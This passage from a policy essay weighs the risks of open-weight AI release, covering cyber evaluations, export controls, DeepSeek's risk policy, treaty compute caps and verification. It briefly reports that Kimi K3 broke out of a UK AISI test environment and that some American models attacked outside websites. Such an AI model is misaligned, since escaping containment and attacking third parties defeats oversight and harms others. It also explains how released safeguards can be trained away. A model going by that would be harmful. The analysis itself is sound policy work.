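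Chip controls are another possible cause of much of what happened. The Decoder notes that the American controls pushed Chinese developers towards models that need less computing power. The controls may also have encouraged them to publish their models, because a company with too few chips to serve foreign customers can let those customers run the model themselves. Some of the alarm over K3 arose because the controls were supposed to prevent such a model, so a closed K3 of the same quality would probably have caused much of the same alarm.

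Commercial demand for AI grew throughout the period, and companies also wanted lower bills. This encouraged both the construction of data centres and the use of cheap Chinese models, so the two could have risen together even if neither caused the other.

The most serious limitation of this evidence is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not publish their best models. Copying makes a lead less valuable only if rivals can copy the leader's model, and the record since 2025 mostly concerns free models from companies that were behind. That record counts against the idea that such models alone can slow the leaders, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the leaders published too.

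One of the House committees' proposals would come a little closer to testing that. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees' national initiative would include "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. In effect, closed developers would let American open projects distil their models. Free American models might then follow the frontier more closely, leaving closed developers less time to profit from each advance. The committees want this because they expect it to help the United States win the race.

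## What dangers does open release bring?

A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block dangerous requests, ban customers who keep making them and strengthen safeguards that prove weak. It can also switch the model off, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, warns that developers lose this control once they publish the weights. A release that lets a rival government catch up also gives the model to criminals and hostile armies, and the developer cannot undo the release.

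### What the developer gives up

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open language model in years to test it further. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Sam Altman said, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely*. This problem had already arisen with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. The official version is no longer available, but copies still circulate widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

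Safeguards are also easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training only changes the weights, so anyone who has the weights can largely undo it with further training. The filters that screen questions and answers on a company's servers don't come with the weights.

Retraining a model need not reduce its ability much. In September 2025 the Chinese company Huawei and Zhejiang University released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that avoids politically sensitive topics and other content that Beijing forbids. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, reports that the new version scored within 1 per cent of the original on several tests of ability, and that DeepSeek apparently had no part in the project. Other users are equally free to make a less restricted version.

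The developer also cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy, so it cannot spot an attack being prepared and warn the victims. If a published model acts dangerously on its own, the developer can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. This is a practical concern, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment belonging to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The reporters Ding and Anderson add that, unlike some American models, K3 did not go on to attack other companies' websites.

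The size of the best models still hinders misuse. At one byte per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so a copy needs at least 35 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says the hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. Most criminals would have to rent chips or go through a company that hosts the model and could look for misuse, but an intelligence agency could buy its own chips.

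### How well can open models hack?

AISI has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it used two kinds of test to estimate how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the first as a set of 70 short tasks. A technically minded beginner could do some of them, while eight usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model generally had ten attempts at it.

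On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the network attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network attack, it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best of its time.

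AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also have no defenders trying to stop the attack. But AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

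The estimated gap of four to seven months between open and closed models could change. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. If the gap had stayed the same, open models would have caught up with them between August and November, but AISI declined to predict this.

A joint British and American test of K3 in July gives a partial answer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the same network attack and 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's testing body.) K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack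 once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. It never used a browser flaw to take full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so with about 20 of the 41.

K3 was therefore a clear advance for open models but still well short of the frontier. It appeared only three months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the result is consistent with a gap of four months or more. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal may find it more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

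### The October attacks

On 29 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, its name for a hacking group linked to China, had used AI to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The campaign began on 17 October, and CrowdStrike observed it for 11 days. According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, the targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear technology.

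The attackers used ARTEX, a freely available program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides the work among several AI agents. They ran it mainly on a DeepSeek model. According to CrowdStrike (2026), a person typing commands would manage up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX sometimes exceeded 1,500. CrowdStrike judged that about 140 of the targets had been compromised, though it had only moderate confidence about some of them, and it confirmed further activity inside nine. The company sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft and Google have also described intrusions that used ARTEX.

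This is good evidence that AI lets a small team attack many targets at once, but much weaker evidence about open release. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a human stayed in charge throughout, that the group also used a second commercial model, and that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These accounts also don't establish whether the attackers downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used its online service. If they used the service, DeepSeek could have noticed them and cut them off, and a closed model with equally lax supervision would have worked just as well.

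Low prices may have mattered more than openness. In AISI's network test, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Anthropic model and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. CrowdStrike found that a single intrusion used about 1.4 billion tokens, which at those rates would cost $1,190 with Anthropic's models and $17 with V4-Pro. A state-backed group can easily afford either. But 200 intrusions of that size would cost about $238,000 with Anthropic's models and $3,300 with V4-Pro, a difference that would matter to a small criminal gang.

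### Biological weapons

AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its cyber tests about other abilities, the most serious of which is helping people make biological weapons. Transformer reported that by December 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models might soon be able to help novices do this. The experiments so far are less alarming than the warnings, but they are getting old.

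In January 2024 OpenAI published a study in which 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

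Answering questions is much easier than laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether AI helps novices in the laboratory, randomly assigning 153 of them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of harmless but relevant tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. Open models have also improved a great deal since then, and the best probably now surpass the closed models of mid-2025 in general ability.

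OpenAI ran the most direct test of an open model's dangers before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a hostile user might. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it was only slightly better than existing open models. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model, but few developers have tried anything as demanding.

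None of these experiments shows that an open model would let a novice build a biological weapon. The case for caution is that a single success could kill an enormous number of people, and that a developer could not withdraw its model if it learned after release that the model could help.

### How much harm does publication add?

Defenders of open release argue that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and found that most studies of misuse had not measured marginal risk. As a hypothetical example, if 100 serious cyberattacks succeeded each year and a new open model raised this to 110, the release would be responsible for ten attacks, even if attackers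 used the model in all 110.

The October attacks fit this argument fairly well, since the attackers could apparently have used other models. Webster adds that an attacker needs skill and resources as well as a model. He asks, without claiming to know, whether any groups with the ability and motive to attack China are held back only because today's open models are not quite good enough.

Small increases in risk accumulate, so judging each release only by what it adds can understate the danger. If ten successive releases each raised the number of successful attacks by 10 per cent, the total would grow from 100 to about 259, although every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little. Each release also becomes part of the baseline against which the next developer assesses its model.

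Another defence is that outside scrutiny makes models safer. AISI agrees that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. Its joint test of K3, before Moonshot published the weights, covered only some of the usual cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. But a developer can publish weights without looking for dangers itself. According to an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies came with published safety test results.

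Scrutiny also helps less with models than with ordinary open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its users want the corrected version and install it. Someone misusing a model has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

Open models can help defenders of computer networks. A hospital can run one privately to look for weaknesses without sending its data to another company, and can rely on the model staying the same. But defenders also benefit from the delay before open models catch up with closed ones. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work while keeping it from everyone else, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Publishing such a model immediately would give it to attackers and defenders at the same time, and a hospital may take months to repair a weakness that an attacker can exploit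 in hours. None of the tests above measured whether attackers or defenders gain more.

### China draws back

In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged the world to "encourage open source and openness". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that month that the company would publish even its most powerful models. Webster noted at the time that Xi had also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable, and that Beijing hadn't decided how to balance openness with control. By December both the government and several companies had moved towards control.

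On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Ministry said in published answers to reporters that terrorists or other hostile groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure and defence systems.

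The draft also covers the weights and source code of leading general models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it
- it has at least two trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

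No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, but four, including K3, had passed the second. The third is so broad that officials could apply it to almost any prominent model. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* mentions a further condition, that the model was trained on "important data", a term Chinese regulators also define broadly.

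China's draft export controls would not ban open release. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that open-source projects would get automatic licences and that the rules would not cover technology already in the public domain. In the meantime, companies must register exports in advance. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites state media as saying on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then gone ahead with their releases. Still, the government would learn of each major release beforehand and would already have a way to refuse it. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models over the internet without a licence, which gives companies a small extra reason to host a model instead of publishing it.

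Companies began to restrict what they released within weeks. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before publishing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon be good enough at hacking, and later at biology, to do real harm.

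Safety may not explain Alibaba's decision. Earlier in the year, the company had kept its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed. Webster attributes this mainly to Alibaba's large cloud business, because customers who cannot download a model have to pay to use it on Alibaba's servers. The company then published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 models and asked companies that hosted them for a share of their revenue.

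As a compromise, developers can reduce a model's dangerous abilities and still release it openly. One method is to leave hacking material out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this was a good balance of cost and effect but not perfect. Work on biological threats gives the method some support. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to these threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge far better than models with ordinary safeguards did, but they could still use the information if someone supplied it with a question. Hacking ability may also be harder to remove, because it draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful.

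### DeepSeek's conditions

On 3 December DeepSeek published its *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, which for the first time gives the company a formal right to withhold the weights of models it considers too dangerous. The Russian article *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, from AiF, lists the four dangers the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over AI. DeepSeek will assess each model for each danger and assign it to one of three levels.

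| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open models, but below the best closed ones | A further risk assessment and approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | A documented margin of safety |

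If an L3 model fails, DeepSeek can delay it, release another version instead or limit some of its abilities, according to Inc. Russia. It may also release L2 models in stages. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) says the company will test models without its online service's protections, since downloaded copies would lack them. DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model online, so it could sell access to a model without releasing its weights. It has not yet withheld any model under the policy and says it still supports openness.

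This is an improvement for a company that published no safety tests with its V3.2 model a year earlier. But DeepSeek makes the decision itself, and it says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. The levels also depend on what other companies have done. A model as good at hacking as the best closed ones would be L3 today. It would drop to L2 if the closed developers moved ahead, and to L1 if a competitor published a better model, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. The policy therefore has the same weakness as the marginal-risk argument.

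### Can rivals rely on voluntary release?

Meinhardt and Nong (2025) had warned of a change like this a year earlier in *Beyond DeepSeek*. They found that government support had contributed substantially to the success of China's open models but was not guaranteed to continue. OpenAI had already shown that a company's strategy can change. In late 2026 Chinese developers had commercial reasons to close their models and growing concerns about misuse, and their government was preparing to license model exports. Any one of these could stop a release.

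A government deciding whether to hold back must consider that its rival might win and not publish. In the earlier race example, copying turned the contest into an assurance game at a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, but only because the winner was certain to publish. If publication is uncertain, each side must think it at least 53 per cent likely, or racing while the other holds back remains the better choice. At a 20 per cent risk, a government that thought publication 50 per cent likely would need to be 46 per cent confident that its rival would hold back, compared with 31 per cent if publication were certain.

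Developers also probably become less likely to publish their models as they approach the frontier. In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, leaders keep their AI models closed for competitive reasons, and DeepSeek's strictest conditions apply once a model matches the best closed ones. It is sensible to be careful about misuse at that point, but that is also when a government that feared losing a race to superintelligence would most need its rival to publish. Neither DeepSeek's policy nor Beijing's draft rules would require anyone to do so.

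## Can treaties and open release work together?

A treaty could require developers to publish their models. Governments that inspected each other's data centres would know roughly which models existed, so none could easily publish an old model and hide a better one. But open release also conflicts with a treaty's limits on who can obtain a dangerous capability, because it spreads capability to everyone, including countries that never signed.

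### A model just under the cap

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and an American company then publishes a model just under that cap. As in the earlier breakout example, a dangerous system would take 10^27 FLOP to train.

The release makes China somewhat less afraid of falling behind, because its companies can download the best legal American model. In the earlier example, with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, a government had to be 62 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. If the free model raised the value of being left behind from 0 to 0.5, the required confidence would fall to 55 per cent. The drop is small because each government mainly fears a secret model above the cap, which nobody would publish.

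The release could also shorten a breakout, since a violator could continue training the published model instead of starting from nothing. The time it needs is roughly

(*D* − *C*) / *S*

where *D* is the compute that a dangerous system takes, *C* is the compute that went into the published model, and *S* is how much the violator's chips can do in a day. The table gives the times for a violator with 20,000 hidden H100s.

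| Treaty cap (illustration) | Starting from nothing | Starting from a published model just under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,450 days | 1,300 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,450 days | 720 days |
| 9 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,450 days | 145 days |

The table probably overstates the saving, because it counts all of the published model's training as useful to the violator. Publication therefore shortens a breakout only a little if the cap is far below the danger level, but a great deal if the cap is close to that level. China would save less time than the table suggests, since its developers could legally train a similar model themselves. Publication would mainly benefit countries and groups that could not train one.

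Many states or groups could be able to violate the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the 29,000 chips needed to train the example model in 100 days would cost about $900 million. Giving the published version 1 per cent more training, perhaps to make it better at hacking, would take only 290 chips, costing about $9 million, and satellites would not detect the site. If five states or groups were able to violate the treaty and each had a 2 per cent chance of trying in a given year, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one tried. With fifty, the chance would be 64 per cent.

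Repeated releases would also create a loophole if the cap applied to each training run separately. Another company could take the published model, train it for almost 10^26 FLOP more, and publish the result for someone else to continue. About ten such runs, all legal, would reach the danger level. To prevent this, a treaty would have to count the compute that went into the starting weights as well as the new training.

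The MIRI draft sets its cap much lower, at 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that much compute and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, and anyone can already download both. So releasing a new model just under the cap would add little at first to what is already available. But if the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, a model at the cap would match R1 after about 15 months. The draft's ban on research into training methods should slow this, but a developer that published its code and methods along with its weights would undermine the ban.

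The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to do 10^24 FLOP, so this rule would prevent a lot of secret training. It would not stop people from removing a published model's safeguards, because that takes far less computation.

A treaty could reduce the conflict by setting a lower compute limit for publishing models than for training them. With a training cap of 10^26 FLOP and a publication limit of 10^25, a published model would save an outsider at most 1 per cent of the compute for the dangerous system. Developers could still run models between the two limits on their own servers and sell access to them. Like any compute cap, the publication limit would have to fall as training methods improved.

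### What rivals could share

Developers can share more than weights. Some information mainly reassures a rival, and some mainly helps it catch up, which is why Bostrom judged different kinds of openness separately.

| What one side shares | Does it reassure a rival? | Does it strengthen a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Yes, if they include embarrassing failures | Slightly, unless they explain how to repeat an attack |
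| Test results | Yes, about the models tested, if the rival can check them | Slightly, but the testing methods may help more |
| Safety methods | Partly, by making an accident less likely | Often |
| Training details | Partly, by showing how a model gained its abilities | Yes, a great deal |
| Weights | Yes, about that model | Yes, a great deal |

Safety methods are the hardest to judge because many also make AI more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This method can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has also inspired a few designs that are more efficient, which would be especially valuable to Chinese developers who are short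 of chips.

Even a method that only made AI more reliable could increase some risks, because an army that trusted its AI more might use it in more places, including ones where a rare failure could start a war. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods for themselves, but argues that even a delay of months could matter if progress became much faster.

This makes sharing safety methods less clearly desirable than Bostrom suggested. The case for sharing is strongest when an accident in one country would harm both. If the American government feared that a Chinese AI might escape everyone's control, it would have good reason to share a method for containing it, even if the method also made Chinese AI somewhat more useful.

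Test results cause a different problem. A rival has little reason to believe a score it cannot check, but letting it repeat the test may reveal how to get better performance from a model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. Evaluators use such techniques to find out how dangerous a model could be, and developers have built this one into some of their products. A test of hacking ability can also help a developer train a model to hack. Rivals could more safely compare tests for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers.

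RAND favours sharing incident reports and procedures for managing risk, because doing so need not reveal how anyone trains a model. The United States might also learn from China, whose three AI regulations in force in early 2025 all required some form of incident reporting. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries first agree on what counts as an AI incident. The United States and China have not yet publicly agreed on a definition for their own incident channel.

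Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of cooperation by asking whether each would advance AI in general, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. They concluded that research on verification and shared safety procedures carried less risk than shared computing infrastructure or joint evaluations. For example, a better way to measure the compute used in a training run does not make the resulting model more capable. Shared procedures mostly contain what both sides already know, which also limits how much reassurance they can provide. Bucknall and colleagues based their conclusions on judgement rather than experiments, and they did not compare the benefits of the four areas.

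One risk of verification research is that a government that helps design the monitoring equipment could hide a flaw in it and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment openly and paying people to find flaws. This is probably the best way to combine openness with a treaty, because publishing the inspectors' software would let both governments examine it without giving either a better AI model.

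Such work has a Cold War precedent. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites without either country having to share a weapon design. The experiment helped the two governments make progress on limiting tests.

### Missile defence and nuclear locks

The United States also offered to share technology with the Soviet Union. President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme on ways to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Mikhail Gorbachev feared that, like the defences the ABM Treaty limited, it would encourage a first strike. Reagan offered to share SDI when they met in Geneva in 1985, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

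Reagan tried again at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the American record of one session, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he offered to sign a treaty at once that would commit the United States to sharing the benefits of missile defence. The sharing would accompany the elimination of ballistic missiles. Gorbachev reportedly replied, "I don't believe you're going to share it" (quoted from another newspaper in the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*). He also objected that the Americans would not even share milking machines.

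*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) treats Reagan's offer to share missile defences as apparently sincere, so bad faith does not explain its failure. The defences did not yet exist, and Reagan had little more than two years left in office. The American military would have opposed sharing them, because a country that knew how they worked could learn how to defeat them. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have been giving up its missiles. During the staff talks, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov said the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust" and that his side could not accept them.

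Savranskaya and Blanton suggest that Gorbachev could have accepted the offer and left Reagan to overcome the opposition at home. That might have tested American intentions with little risk if the Soviet Union could have kept its missiles until the technology arrived. But Reagan's offer tied sharing the technology to giving up missiles, and a Soviet leader who had already destroyed many of them could have done little if a later president refused to share.

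American openness about permissive action links was much more successful. These electronic locks prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code, and in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Kissinger and Allison add in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that each superpower was in danger if rogue actors in the other country got hold of a bomb.

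The locks already existed, and the United States would be safer as soon as the Soviet Union used them. Soviet leaders did not have to give up any weapons in return or rely on a future president's promise. By contrast, Reagan asked them to accept a permanent loss in exchange for a benefit that the United States could later withhold.

Sharing the locks was not always possible. RAND says that earlier contact between experts helped with the Soviet Union, while the lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at a higher state of readiness. RAND has the same worry about making Chinese military AI more reliable.

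An American promise to share superintelligence after China had stopped its own projects would resemble Reagan's offer. China would give up its chance of building the technology before the United States had anything to share, and once the United States succeeded, it would have less need to keep its promise. A working method for stopping an AI agent that had escaped human control would be more like the nuclear locks. American developers could explain it now, and the United States would benefit if Chinese developers used it, even without a wider agreement.

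Contact between experts may be harder to arrange than it was a decade ago. China and the United States opened a nuclear-security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries met at the centre unofficially in July 2026.

### A joint laboratory

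Some researchers would avoid the problem of what to share by having rivals build advanced AI together. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Members would be open with each other inside the laboratory and would ban such work everywhere else by treaty. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed a similar plan for dangerous nuclear plants.

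The main objection is that the leading countries would have to give up control of a technology on which their survival might depend. Kissinger and Allison say that no great power has ever done this while fearing that a competitor might use the technology against it. They note that even Britain and France, which had American nuclear protection, built their own bombs. Supporters can reply that a joint laboratory would remove this fear, but it could do so only if each member believed that no other had a secret project. The laboratory would therefore need the same inspections as a treaty. Its scientists would also learn the most advanced methods and could take them home, which would shorten the time a member needed for a breakout.

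A joint laboratory might also build a dangerous system by mistake. Scher and colleagues think no one, not even an international body, yet knows how to make a superintelligence share human values, so they would rather stop everyone from building one than put a single institution in charge of it.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss a more modest option, a shared computing cluster for safety research. It could pool money and expertise, as the particle-physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station do. Governments could also use it to try out verification methods on a machine they had helped to build. A member might tamper with the system or use the chips for dangerous work, but the other members would be more likely to notice than if it did so at home.

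Large international projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues mention that ITER, a fusion-energy project whose members include China, Russia and the United States, is nine years behind schedule. A cluster could open sooner if governments used existing chips and began with a few narrow experiments. Governments would find a cluster much easier to accept than a single world laboratory, because neither country would have to give up its own AI projects to take part. But since those projects would continue, the cluster would not slow the race by itself.
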